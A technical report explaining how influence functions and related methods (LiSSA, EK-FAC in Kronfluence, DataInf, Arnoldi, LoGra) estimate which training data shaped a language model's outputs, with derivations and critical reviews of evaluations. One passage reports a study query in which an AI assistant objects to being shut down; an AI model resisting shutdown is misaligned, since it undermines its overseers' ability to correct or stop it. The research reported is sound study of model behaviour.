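# Scaling training data attribution to large language models: Arnoldi, DataInf, Kronfluence, LoGra and LESS

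## What an influence score measures and why it is expensive

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a given behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour is usually a single output or test example, called the query, and is usually measured by the model's loss on it, which falls as the model predicts the query better. Developers use attribution to find mislabelled data and debug models. Safety researchers also want to know whether a model produced a worrying output by copying a passage from the training set or by drawing on something more general.

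*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) defines the true influence of a training example on a query as the query's loss after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. If removing the example raises the loss, the example was helping. Measuring this for every example takes one extra training run per example, and a language model's corpus holds many millions of text sequences. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a single pretraining run already cost millions of dollars in 2023. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from the trained model alone, using the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought into deep learning.

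### From removal to a formula

Suppose the parameters θ minimise the average loss over n training examples. Instead of deleting an example z, give it slightly more weight: add ε times its loss to the training objective and call the new minimum θ(ε). The gradient of the objective is zero at a minimum, so

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The sum becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters (also called the curvature). The other term becomes ∇L(z). Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

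dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The parameters move so as to reduce the loss on z. They move far in directions where the training loss is flat and only a little where it curves steeply. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate

dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which flips the sign. Dropping the constant 1/n leaves the influence score:

score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

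In the rest of this report, a positive score means that giving the training example more weight lowers the query's loss, or equivalently that removing it raises the loss. The papers use different conventions. Koh and Liang report the derivative with its minus sign, so a helpful example gets a negative score, and *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does the same. Schioppa and colleagues drop the minus sign, as does *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). Grosse and colleagues keep it but measure the query's log-probability instead of its loss, which reverses the sign again, so helpful examples get positive scores.

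Without H⁻¹, the score is just the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how well they match. Koh and Liang showed the effect of leaving out the Hessian on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of the same digit as the test image were harmful, but without the Hessian they all looked helpful, and every image of the other digit looked harmful.

### Two costs

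The first difficulty is applying the inverse Hessian. A layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an ordinary size in a language model of several billion parameters, has 16.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes more than a petabyte, and the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

Fine-tuning often trains far fewer parameters, because LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. With added matrices of rank 8, the same layer has 65,536 trainable parameters and a Hessian of about 4.3 billion entries, which is still large but much more manageable.

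Second, an influence score requires a gradient for every training example. For the example layer, one gradient takes 67 megabytes, and a million take 67 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues note that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining did. Full gradients are too big to keep, and reading them back from disk would take longer than recomputing them, so each new query requires another pass over the whole corpus.

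One first computes H⁻¹∇L(q) and then takes its dot product with each training gradient. In this order, the computationally heavy inverse is applied once per query instead of once per training example. Later methods mostly reduce the computation in one of these two steps. EK-FAC and DataInf replace the inverse with formulas that are faster to compute, while Arnoldi and LoGra shrink the gradients.

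### LiSSA, the older solver

Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian at all. Automatic differentiation can produce the product of H with any vector v for roughly the price of one gradient. LiSSA (the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, by Agarwal and colleagues) turns a series of such products into an estimate of H⁻¹v. It starts from r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁,

with H estimated afresh at each step from a few random training examples. If r stops changing, then Hr = v, so r is the vector wanted.

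In a direction with curvature h, each step of the recursion multiplies the remaining error by 1 − h. If h = 3, the factor is −2, so the error doubles in size at every step and the recursion diverges. Scaling the Hessian down until its largest eigenvalue is below one prevents this, but it also shrinks the small eigenvalues. A direction whose scaled curvature is 0.001 needs about 4,600 steps to come within one per cent of the answer. Koh and Liang treated the scaling as another setting to tune.

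They ran 5,000 steps, averaged over ten repeats, for a classifier with 7,840 parameters. For larger networks, Grosse and colleagues report that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and that the steps must be repeated for every new query. Schioppa and colleagues add that memory limits force users to estimate H from one example per step, which makes the estimate noisy. Stopping early saves time but underestimates the flat directions that converge slowly.

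### What damping does to the question

The derivation assumed that training had converged to a unique minimum with a positive-definite Hessian, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Language models satisfy none of these assumptions. Developers stop training before convergence to save compute and avoid overfitting. Large networks also have many equally good solutions, so the loss has zero curvature in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues.

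The standard fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every diagonal entry of H and inverts H + λI instead. Most recent work also replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that treats the network as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. Damping changes the estimate because the score now divides each direction by its curvature plus λ, so flat directions count for less. As λ grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain gradient dot product.

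In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out what the damped score estimates and gave five reasons why scores disagree with retraining. Three arise because the score and retraining measure different things. First, damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from the trained weights. Second, retraining starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Third, retraining a model that had not converged mixes in the effect of training for longer. The other two reasons are errors from the straight-line approximation and from the solver. Across their tasks, which included a two-layer language model, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement.

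The better-matching target is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Computing it for a removed example means training further from the trained weights to raise the loss on that example, while penalising changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training data. For a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76, in the same order. Each correlation is based on only 20 removed examples, but the PBRF matches the scores much better in both networks.

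Koh and Liang had earlier found a correlation of 0.86 between influence scores and the results of retraining for an unconverged network. Their test was easier because the network had only 2,616 parameters, retraining started from the trained weights, and they looked only at the 100 most influential examples.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from what would happen if the model were retrained without a document. That is fair, but a good match with the PBRF shows only that the linear approximation and the solver work. It does not show that the scores predict the result of retraining, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this gap untested. Recent users have adjusted their claims. For example, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, treats scores as a model's response to extra weight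 on a sentence, not as a forecast of retraining.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses further training instead of retraining as the target. Someone who downloads an open-weights model usually cannot rerun its training, but they can train it a little more, once with the example and once without, and compare the results. Damped influence scores and gradient dot products both approximate this difference without assuming convergence. In the paper's experiments, the dot products tracked short further training well but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the dot products at their best.

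### How researchers check the scores

The oldest check is to plant errors in the training data and see whether influence scores find them. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and ranked the emails by self-influence, the score of an example on itself. Inspecting emails in that order found the flipped labels faster than inspecting them by highest training loss or at random. The test takes little compute and the right answers are known, but a method can be good at spotting outliers without being able to trace an output to its sources. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) also warn in *TRAK* that such results depend heavily on the details of the task.

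The corresponding test for language models checks whether documents known to support a fact rank near the top. The test's correct answers are doubtful, because if a corpus states a fact fifty times, deleting one statement may change nothing, yet the test counts all fifty as correct. For this reason, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark that varies redundancy separately from the number of facts and distractors.

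In a more careful version, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences showing a certain grammatical pattern, and kept only the queries that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. For the largest model, the share of top-ten examples containing the pattern reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Most of the misses were still related to the query. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" plausibly helps a model with "the boy hurt himself". BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model at all, scored 100% on reflexives. So a low retrieval score does not prove that an attribution is wrong, and a high score can come from word overlap.

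The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, tests predictions about retraining directly. It works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each of the same size, and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. (If the output is a loss, the sign flips, since positive scores mean lower loss.)
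4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, and average over queries.

Park and colleagues say the test needs 100 to 500 models, which in practice limits it to small models or short fine-tuning runs. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 on WikiText-2, with 100 subsets that each keep half the data. A high LDS is good evidence that the scores help predict how sizeable changes to the data affect the model. It is much weaker evidence that the top-ranked document mattered, because each prediction sums the scores of thousands of examples. Summing also assumes that the examples' effects are additive, and Bae and colleagues found that the accuracy of the linear approximation falls sharply as more examples are removed.

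The tail-patch score needs no retraining, so it suits large models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) takes one extra training step on a single top-ranked example, measures the rise in the probability of the correct answer, and averages this over the top ten examples. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead takes one step on the top 128 together and records the change in log-probability, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. Both versions test whether the chosen examples help the model now, not whether the model learned the answer from them, and both ignore lower-ranked examples. The test may also favor methods that leave out the Hessian, because for a small step of plain gradient descent, the drop in the query's loss is proportional to the gradient dot product.

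Removing examples and retraining is closest to the original definition, but the results are noisy. Two runs on identical data end up with different weights, and this difference usually matters more than one missing example. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a removal test on GPT2-small with 50 examples, picked at random before any scoring. For each of 50 random seeds, the test trains one model on all the data and 50 models that each lack one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed share their starting weights and data order, and averaging over seeds removes much of the remaining noise. Because the examples were picked at random, the test can include ones that a method doesn't rank highest, though few of the 50 are likely to matter much to any particular query. A second test in the paper removes groups of examples from the full corpus to see how useful the ranking is for choosing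 data to remove.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) instead removes the noise by fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that the output depends only on the data. The result holds for one training run, whereas an average over seeds describes what the training procedure tends to produce. A method that does well on one can do badly on the other.

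## Approximating the inverse Hessian: EK-FAC in Kronfluence, and DataInf

LiSSA is slow because it has to start again for every query. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and DataInf instead assume the Hessian has a simple form whose inverse can be written down directly. EK-FAC relies on the structure of linear layers and works on large pretrained models. DataInf uses a rougher approximation, intended for models fine-tuned with LoRA.

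### How EK-FAC works

A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by its weight matrix W to give an output vector s = Wa. Backpropagation computes δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to s, and the gradient with respect to W is δaᵀ. In a 4,096-wide layer, all 16.8 million entries of one token's gradient therefore come from two vectors of 4,096 numbers.

For language models trained in the usual way, the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the average outer product of the flattened gradient with itself, as long as one draws the "correct" next tokens from the model's own predictions and not from the training text. For a single token, the entry for weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average of δᵢδₖaⱼaₗ. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, ignores curvature between different layers and treats a and δ as independent, so that

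average(δᵢδₖaⱼaₗ) ≈ average(δᵢδₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ).

The layer's approximate Hessian is A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ, S is the average of δδᵀ, and the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A and S have 16.8 million entries each, while the full Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Inverting the approximation requires only A⁻¹ and S⁻¹, which are the same size as A and S. If V is the query gradient in the shape of the weight matrix, applying the inverse Hessian gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

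Damping spoils this shortcut, because A ⊗ S + λI is not a Kronecker product. But adding λI leaves the eigenvectors alone and simply adds λ to each eigenvalue, so it helps to work with eigenvectors. Grosse and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of training text, recording a and δ at every token, and average to get A and S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S, as the columns of two matrices Q_A and Q_S.
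3. Run the model on the sample again. Express each sequence's gradient in the new coordinates, square the entries and average them. This gives a table Λ with one eigenvalue for each weight.
4. For each query, compute Q_SᵀVQ_A, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ, and rotate the result back.

The third step corrects the eigenvalues. Plain K-FAC skips this step and multiplies each eigenvalue of A by each eigenvalue of S. The correction makes the curvature along each eigenvector right on average, but it still leaves out interactions between eigenvectors.

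In language models, the correction accounts for correlations between tokens, which the first step treats as independent. The gradient for a sequence sums contributions from all its tokens, so if all 512 tokens in a sequence pushed the weights in the same direction, the true curvature in that direction would be 512 times the estimate. Grosse and colleagues expect such correlations to be strong for, say, the topic of a text and weak for grammatical roles, so no single rescaling would correct the estimate. The third step captures these differences because it uses the summed gradients.

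Together, Q_A, Q_S and Λ take about 200 megabytes for the example layer, three times as much as its weights. If a layer's output is four times as wide as its input, the ratio rises to 5.25. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each layer's Hessian into smaller blocks. They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights. They treated the attention weights as fixed, so their scores exclude any effect a training example had on those weights.

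### Searching a pretraining corpus

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than the gradient dot product did. With several queries, it was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even counting the time spent fitting A, S and Λ.

The gradients of the training examples still have to be computed. One option was to compute them only for the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it discards texts that are related in meaning but use different words, and those are often the interesting ones. The other option, query batching, was to keep many preconditioned query gradients (the vectors H⁻¹∇L(q)) in memory, compute each training gradient once, and take its dot product with all of them.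 To fit the query gradients in memory, Grosse and colleagues stored a rank-32 approximation of each one. In the example layer, the approximation takes 1/64 of the space, and it barely changed the scores on a model with 52 billion parameters.

With batching, they could scan at least 10 million sequences. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a passage of fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

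Influence was also spread widely. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the outputs they studied came from many training examples rather than a few memorised ones. However, sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether these results were errors of the method or real effects.

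EK-FAC can also speed up an iterative solver instead of replacing it. Each LiSSA step adds the remaining error, v − Hr, to the current estimate r. Multiplying that error by EK-FAC's approximate inverse Hessian before adding it makes flat directions converge at roughly the same speed as steep ones, to the extent that EK-FAC is accurate. The solver can then recover the interactions that EK-FAC leaves out, but every query again needs its own series of Hessian-vector products.

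### Kronfluence and later libraries

Kronfluence is a PyTorch package that implements K-FAC and EK-FAC. Ecosyste.ms' *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2024), an index page that reproduces the package's documentation, describes a two-stage workflow. The user supplies a trained model, the datasets and a definition of the task. One command then fits the EK-FAC factors and saves them under a name, and a second loads them and computes a score for every pair of query and training example. Later queries can reuse the factors but need a new pass over the training data.

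The package handles linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions, so the scores leave out parameters such as token embeddings. To save memory, users can store numbers at lower precision, recompute intermediate values instead of keeping them (gradient checkpointing), or split the model across GPUs. The documentation mentions Llama-3-8B as a large model that works, and recommends LogIX, a library from a related project that compresses gradients, for larger models or many queries. DepScope's *kronfluence* (2024) lists version 1.0.1, last updated on 17 July 2024, and rates the package's maintenance poorly.

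Two newer libraries make the gradients easier to reuse. Bergson can collect them during or after training and store them on disk, compressed or in full. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stores each gradient as its vectors a and δ, multiplies them out only when that takes less computation, and works with existing training code without changes. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it needed about a fifth of the GPU memory that Kronfluence used for K-FAC and EK-FAC. The two memory figures aren't quite comparable, because dattri-LLM compressed a and δ to 64 numbers each while Kronfluence kept them at full size. dattri-LLM also ran both methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four GPUs.

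Bergson also includes MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run and so needs no approximation of the Hessian. According to Bergson's documentation, MAGIC takes as much compute as three to five training runs, and its scores have a correlation above 0.9 with the results of retraining "in well-behaved settings". The same documentation lists one to two training runs and a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 for EK-FAC.

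Liu and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. MAGIC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the changes in loss. AdamW-influence, another method that follows the training run, reached 0.845 in less time. Such methods offer a large gain in accuracy to someone who can replay the training and has only a few queries, but they can't be used with only the final weights.

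### DataInf

EK-FAC needs two passes over a sample of the data and several eigendecompositions before it can produce a score. DataInf skips both. Kwon and colleagues begin by replacing each layer's Hessian with the average outer product of the training gradients gᵢ. Unlike Grosse and colleagues, they compute these gradients with the real labels, which in general gives a poorer estimate of the curvature. The damped matrix is then an average of n simple matrices, one per training example. DataInf inverts each of these and averages the results, instead of averaging first and inverting afterwards:

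((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Each matrix on the right is a rank-one matrix plus a multiple of the identity, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives its inverse:

(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + |gᵢ|²)).

Applying this to a query gradient takes only dot products and vector sums. The computation for each training example is proportional to the number of parameters, and there is no large matrix to store.

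The swap is approximate. Suppose a model has two parameters and two training examples with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), the query gradient is (1, 1), and the damping is 1. The average outer product has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so the damped matrix has 3 and 1.5. DataInf instead averages two inverses, one with 0.2 and 1 on its diagonal and the other with 1 and 0.5.

| Method | Diagonal of the inverse | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (0, 1) |
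|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DataInf | 0.6, 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient dot product | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The exact scores are equal because the first gradient is twice as long but lies in a direction with twice the damped curvature. DataInf only partly corrects for the curvature. The second example has no gradient in the first direction, so its inverse there is 1, as in the dot product, which raises the average inverse.

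In a large layer the problem gets worse, because most training gradients have almost no component in any given direction. Compared with the dot product, DataInf shrinks each direction by some fraction, 0.4 and 0.25 in the example. These fractions always add up to less than one, no matter how many parameters the layer has, whereas the exact inverse has no such limit. DataInf can almost remove a direction that nearly all the gradients share, but it can then shrink the others only slightly.

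Kwon and colleagues also prove that, if the gradients and damping are bounded, the error in a layer's inverse grows at most with the square of its number of parameters. A rank-8 LoRA version has 256 times fewer trainable parameters than the full 4,096-wide layer, which makes the bound about 65,000 times smaller. This is a reason to prefer DataInf for small LoRA layers, but an upper bound can't show that the error there is small.

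To measure the error, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, on four tasks from the GLUE benchmark and compared each method's scores with those from an exact inverse. On GLUE-MRPC with rank-1 LoRA, the correlation was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the gradient dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4, which is consistent with the bound. LiSSA ran for only ten steps, far fewer than it usually needs, so its result is weak evidence of how well a properly tuned solver would do.

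The savings in time are much clearer. On GLUE-QQP, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, while LiSSA took 70 seconds and the exact method took 11,279. The test was to find training examples with flipped labels, and DataInf did about as well as the exact scores, sometimes better. Since DataInf approximates those scores, the fact that it sometimes beats them suggests that finding flipped labels is not a good measure of how accurate an influence score is.

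The most striking result comes from Llama-2-13B-chat, which Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned on ten classes of maths problems with 90 training examples each. For each test problem, they measured what share of the 90 highest-ranked training examples belonged to the same class. The average was 0.999 for DataInf and 0.258 for the gradient dot product, compared with 0.1 for random guessing. DataInf probably does better because the gradients of all the maths problems share a large component, which it can remove.

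But sharing a class is only a proxy for influence, since a problem from another class might have taught the model useful arithmetic. A search for similar text, which the test didn't include, might also have scored well. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on proxies, and they didn't retrain a model without the top-ranked examples in any of these tests. Their results show that DataInf is fast and good at finding examples of the same kind as the query, but they don't establish whether those examples caused the model's answer.

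### K-FAC when the source is known

In their November 2026 study, Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to testing causation by retraining their models without the relevant sentences. They compared K-FAC with gradient similarity and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. On the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and gradient similarity was weakest overall.

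Results varied more by grammatical phenomenon than by method. The share of top-ten examples with the target pattern was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 51% for the word order of questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation. BM25, the keyword search that was perfect on reflexives, also equalled the best attribution method on questions, but it did worse on "there are" sentences and on words that need a negation.

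To get these figures, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version of it. For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. Someone tracing an ordinary model output would therefore have to write a suitable incorrect version first.

Facts were harder to trace. A sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. At most 35% of the top ten results were hits, or 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two parts. Some of these may have helped the model guess the answer. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because Sindlinger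 and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives very short texts more weight.

Unlike the method of Grosse and colleagues, the K-FAC in this study compresses the gradients with random projections and omits the eigenvalue correction. In a smaller comparison, the average share of hits across the four grammatical phenomena was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC when both used the full-size curvature before compressing. It was 54.1% for the less computationally demanding version in the main experiments, which combines the two operations. The eigenvalue correction made almost no difference to the top ten. It might matter more for long documents, which leave more room for correlations between distant tokens than the single sentences scored in these tests.

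Scores from query batching with rank-32 approximations had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the compressed versions. Grosse and colleagues had found that the same rank caused almost no error, but they compared it with uncompressed scores from a much larger model. Sindlinger and colleagues used only 16 queries per phenomenon for this check and did not establish which approximation caused the difference. The share of hits with query batching was at most six percentage points below that of the best alternative.

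## Compressing gradients so that they can be stored and reused: Arnoldi and LoGra

EK-FAC and DataInf make the inverse Hessian faster to apply, but each new query still needs every training gradient. Projection methods compress each gradient until it is small enough to save. They choose a matrix P with k rows, where k is the projection dimension, and compute the score in the small space that P maps to:

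score(z, q) ≈ (P∇L(q))ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L(z)).

The matrix to invert is now k by k. The user computes and saves P∇L(z) for every training example in one pass over the data. For a new query, the user computes one compressed gradient, applies the small inverse and takes the dot product of the result with each saved vector. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out that this turns attribution into a vector search, for which fast software already exists. The library that *Bergson* (2026) introduces, for example, can build approximate nearest-neighbour indices.

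### Arnoldi iteration

Schioppa and colleagues fill P with the directions in which the loss curves most. They find these directions with Arnoldi iteration, a method for computing eigenvectors that dates from 1951:

1. Start with a random vector that has one entry per model parameter, scaled to length one.
2. Multiply the latest vector by the Hessian, without building the Hessian, as LiSSA does. This stretches the vector most along the steepest directions.
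3. Subtract whatever lies along the earlier vectors, scale the remainder to length one, and record the coefficients in a small table.
4. After n rounds, compute the table's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalues approximate the largest ones of the Hessian, and the eigenvectors give the matching directions as mixtures of the n vectors.
5. Keep the top k directions as the rows of P. To compute a score, divide each component by its eigenvalue.

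Schioppa and colleagues ran 200 rounds, estimating the Hessian from 512 examples in each, and usually kept 10 to 100 directions. Forward-mode differentiation computes a gradient's component along one direction without computing the full gradient, so large batches fit in memory.

### Does it discard the wrong directions?

Dividing by the curvature gives the most weight to the flattest directions, which Arnoldi discards. Suppose two gradients each have a component of 1 along two directions, one with curvature 10 and the other with curvature 0.01. The steep direction adds 0.1 to the score and the flat one adds 100.

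Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice with two lemmas. The first treats the effect of removing an example as a shift to the minimum of a quadratic function. An error of size ε along a direction with curvature h raises that function by only ε²h/2, so errors in flat directions hardly change its value. This doesn't answer the objection, because the function approximates the training loss, while attribution concerns the query's loss. The same error changes the query's loss by ε times the query gradient's component along that direction, however flat the training loss is there.

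The second lemma is more convincing. If the estimate of the Hessian contains noise of similar size in every direction, the variance of H⁻¹v along a direction with curvature h is proportional to 1/h². A direction that is 100 times flatter has 10,000 times the variance, so its large contribution may be mostly noise. This fits the results of one experiment on a digit classifier with 3,000 parameters, where Arnoldi with enough directions found mislabelled images better than the exact Hessian did. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that near-zero eigenvalues spoiled the exact inverse.

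Choe and colleagues add a different argument. If the Hessian is the average outer product of the training gradients, the mean squared component of those gradients along an eigenvector equals the corresponding eigenvalue. Gradients therefore tend to be small in flat directions, unlike in the example above. If query gradients follow the same distribution, this scaling cancels the division by curvature, so every direction contributes a term of similar typical size. Damping then acts as a soft cut-off on flat directions, rather than the hard cut-off of discarding them. It multiplies each term by h/(h + λ), which is 0.91 where the curvature h is ten times the damping λ and 0.09 where it is a tenth of λ.

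There may be many flat directions, though, and their small terms add up. The sum of h/(h + λ) over all directions is called the effective dimension. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that a random projection preserves damped scores if k is large enough relative to the effective dimension. Without damping, k must be at least the rank of the Hessian, which in a large network is roughly the number of training examples. In their tests on small image classifiers, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) came close to its best when k was 10 to 100 times the effective dimension.

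Heavier damping lowers the effective dimension and makes compression more accurate, but Hu and colleagues found that the LDS usually peaked at moderate damping. They also cite evidence that low-curvature directions matter for predicting the effect of actually removing an example. Discarding these directions is safe for reproducing the damped score, but possibly not for predicting the results of retraining.

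### Results and limits of Arnoldi

Schioppa and colleagues mostly tested whether self-influence could find bad training data. For a German-to-English translation model, they took 4,096 sentence pairs and shuffled the translations in 256 of them. Arnoldi with ten directions had an average precision of 47.8, where 100 means that every corrupted pair ranks above every clean one. A random projection of the same size, with no Hessian, scored 31.3, and a random order would score about 6.

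They then filtered Paracrawl, a noisy collection of 100 million sentence pairs from the web. Training on the 10% with the lowest self-influence gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 30.8, compared with 17.8 for training on everything. Random projection, which doesn't use a Hessian, reached 28.6. Self-influence without a Hessian only estimates the gradient's squared length, so most of the 13-point gain came from avoiding examples with large gradients, and the curvature added about two points.

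On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, random projection did slightly better than Arnoldi. With ten directions, its average precision was 87.7 and Arnoldi's was 84.0. With a hundred, the scores were 93.9 and 92.9. Estimating the Hessian from the full dataset barely changed the results, so noise in the estimate does not explain Arnoldi's lower scores. The two methods also nearly tied on a large vision transformer. Curvature evidently helps find bad data in some models but not in others. None of these figures measures how well Arnoldi traces an output to its sources.

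That vision transformer, with 300 million parameters, was the largest model they tried, and the 200 rounds took 15 hours. Memory is a tighter limit than time, because each direction has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 directions at four bytes per entry would take 3.2 terabytes. Choe and colleagues report that Arnoldi ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, even on GPUs with 80 GB.

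### How LoGra avoids the large matrices

Ordinary random projection has the same problem. Compressing the gradient of a 4,096-wide layer to 4,096 numbers requires a P with 69 billion entries, which takes up about 137 GB at 16-bit precision. TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, uses a custom GPU program to avoid holding P in memory, but it has to form each full gradient first. Arnoldi avoids forming the full gradients but has to hold P. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced, avoids both forming the full gradients and holding P.

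Like K-FAC, it relies on the fact that one token's gradient is δaᵀ, and it shrinks the two vectors before multiplying them. With two matrices P_in and P_out, each 64 by 4,096, the compressed gradient of a sequence is

Σₜ (P_out δₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens. The result is a 64-by-64 matrix, the same one that compressing the rows and columns of the full gradient would give. The two projection matrices together take about 1 MB, and each saved gradient takes 8 KB for this layer instead of 34 MB.

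Compressing the two sides separately makes the error harder to reduce. In the guarantees of Hu and colleagues, halving the error takes four times as many numbers per gradient with an ordinary random projection but sixteen times as many with a two-sided one, because each small matrix must be accurate by itself.

LoGra adds three small layers beside each original one: P_in, a 64-by-64 matrix B filled with zeros, and the transpose of P_out. The combined output is Wa + P_outᵀBP_in a. Because B is zero, the model's output doesn't change, but the gradient with respect to B is the compressed gradient, so ordinary backpropagation computes it. The arrangement is LoRA with an extra matrix in the middle. Choe and colleagues also released LogIX, a software package that attaches to existing training code, saves the gradients, and loads them from disk while the GPU computes scores.

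The projection matrices can be random, or they can hold the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's matrices A and S. The second option, which Choe and colleagues call PCA initialisation, roughly keeps the steepest directions, as Arnoldi does. It beat random initialisation on two image benchmarks but did relatively poorly on GPT-2, perhaps because their version of K-FAC didn't account for a transformer layer applying the same weights to many tokens. They therefore used random matrices for large language models. The soft cut-off argument doesn't really justify random matrices, since a random projection is no more likely to keep steep directions than flat ones. The theorem of Hu and colleagues is a better justification.

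In retraining tests on three small benchmarks, including GPT-2 on WikiText, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but clearly more accurate than the other methods. These tests used 128-by-128 projections, which store one number for every 144 in the gradients of GPT-2's largest layers. The tests on larger models used 64-by-64 projections, which store one for every 4,096 in the example layer's gradient. Choe and colleagues did not retrain these larger models to check the scores.

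They read the top results instead. For a Llama 3 answer about manipulating dreams, the top document was an article on inducing lucid dreams. For a GPT2-XL answer on whether people can fall in love with robots, the top document was an article about campaign finance.

### The 6,500-fold speed-up

Choe and colleagues scored 1 billion tokens of web text for Llama3-8B-Instruct on one A100 GPU. When both methods processed four queries at a time, LoGra handled 1,600 pairs of query and training example per second, 131 times as many as EK-FAC's 12.2. LoGra handled 79,004 pairs per second when it processed 256 queries at a time.

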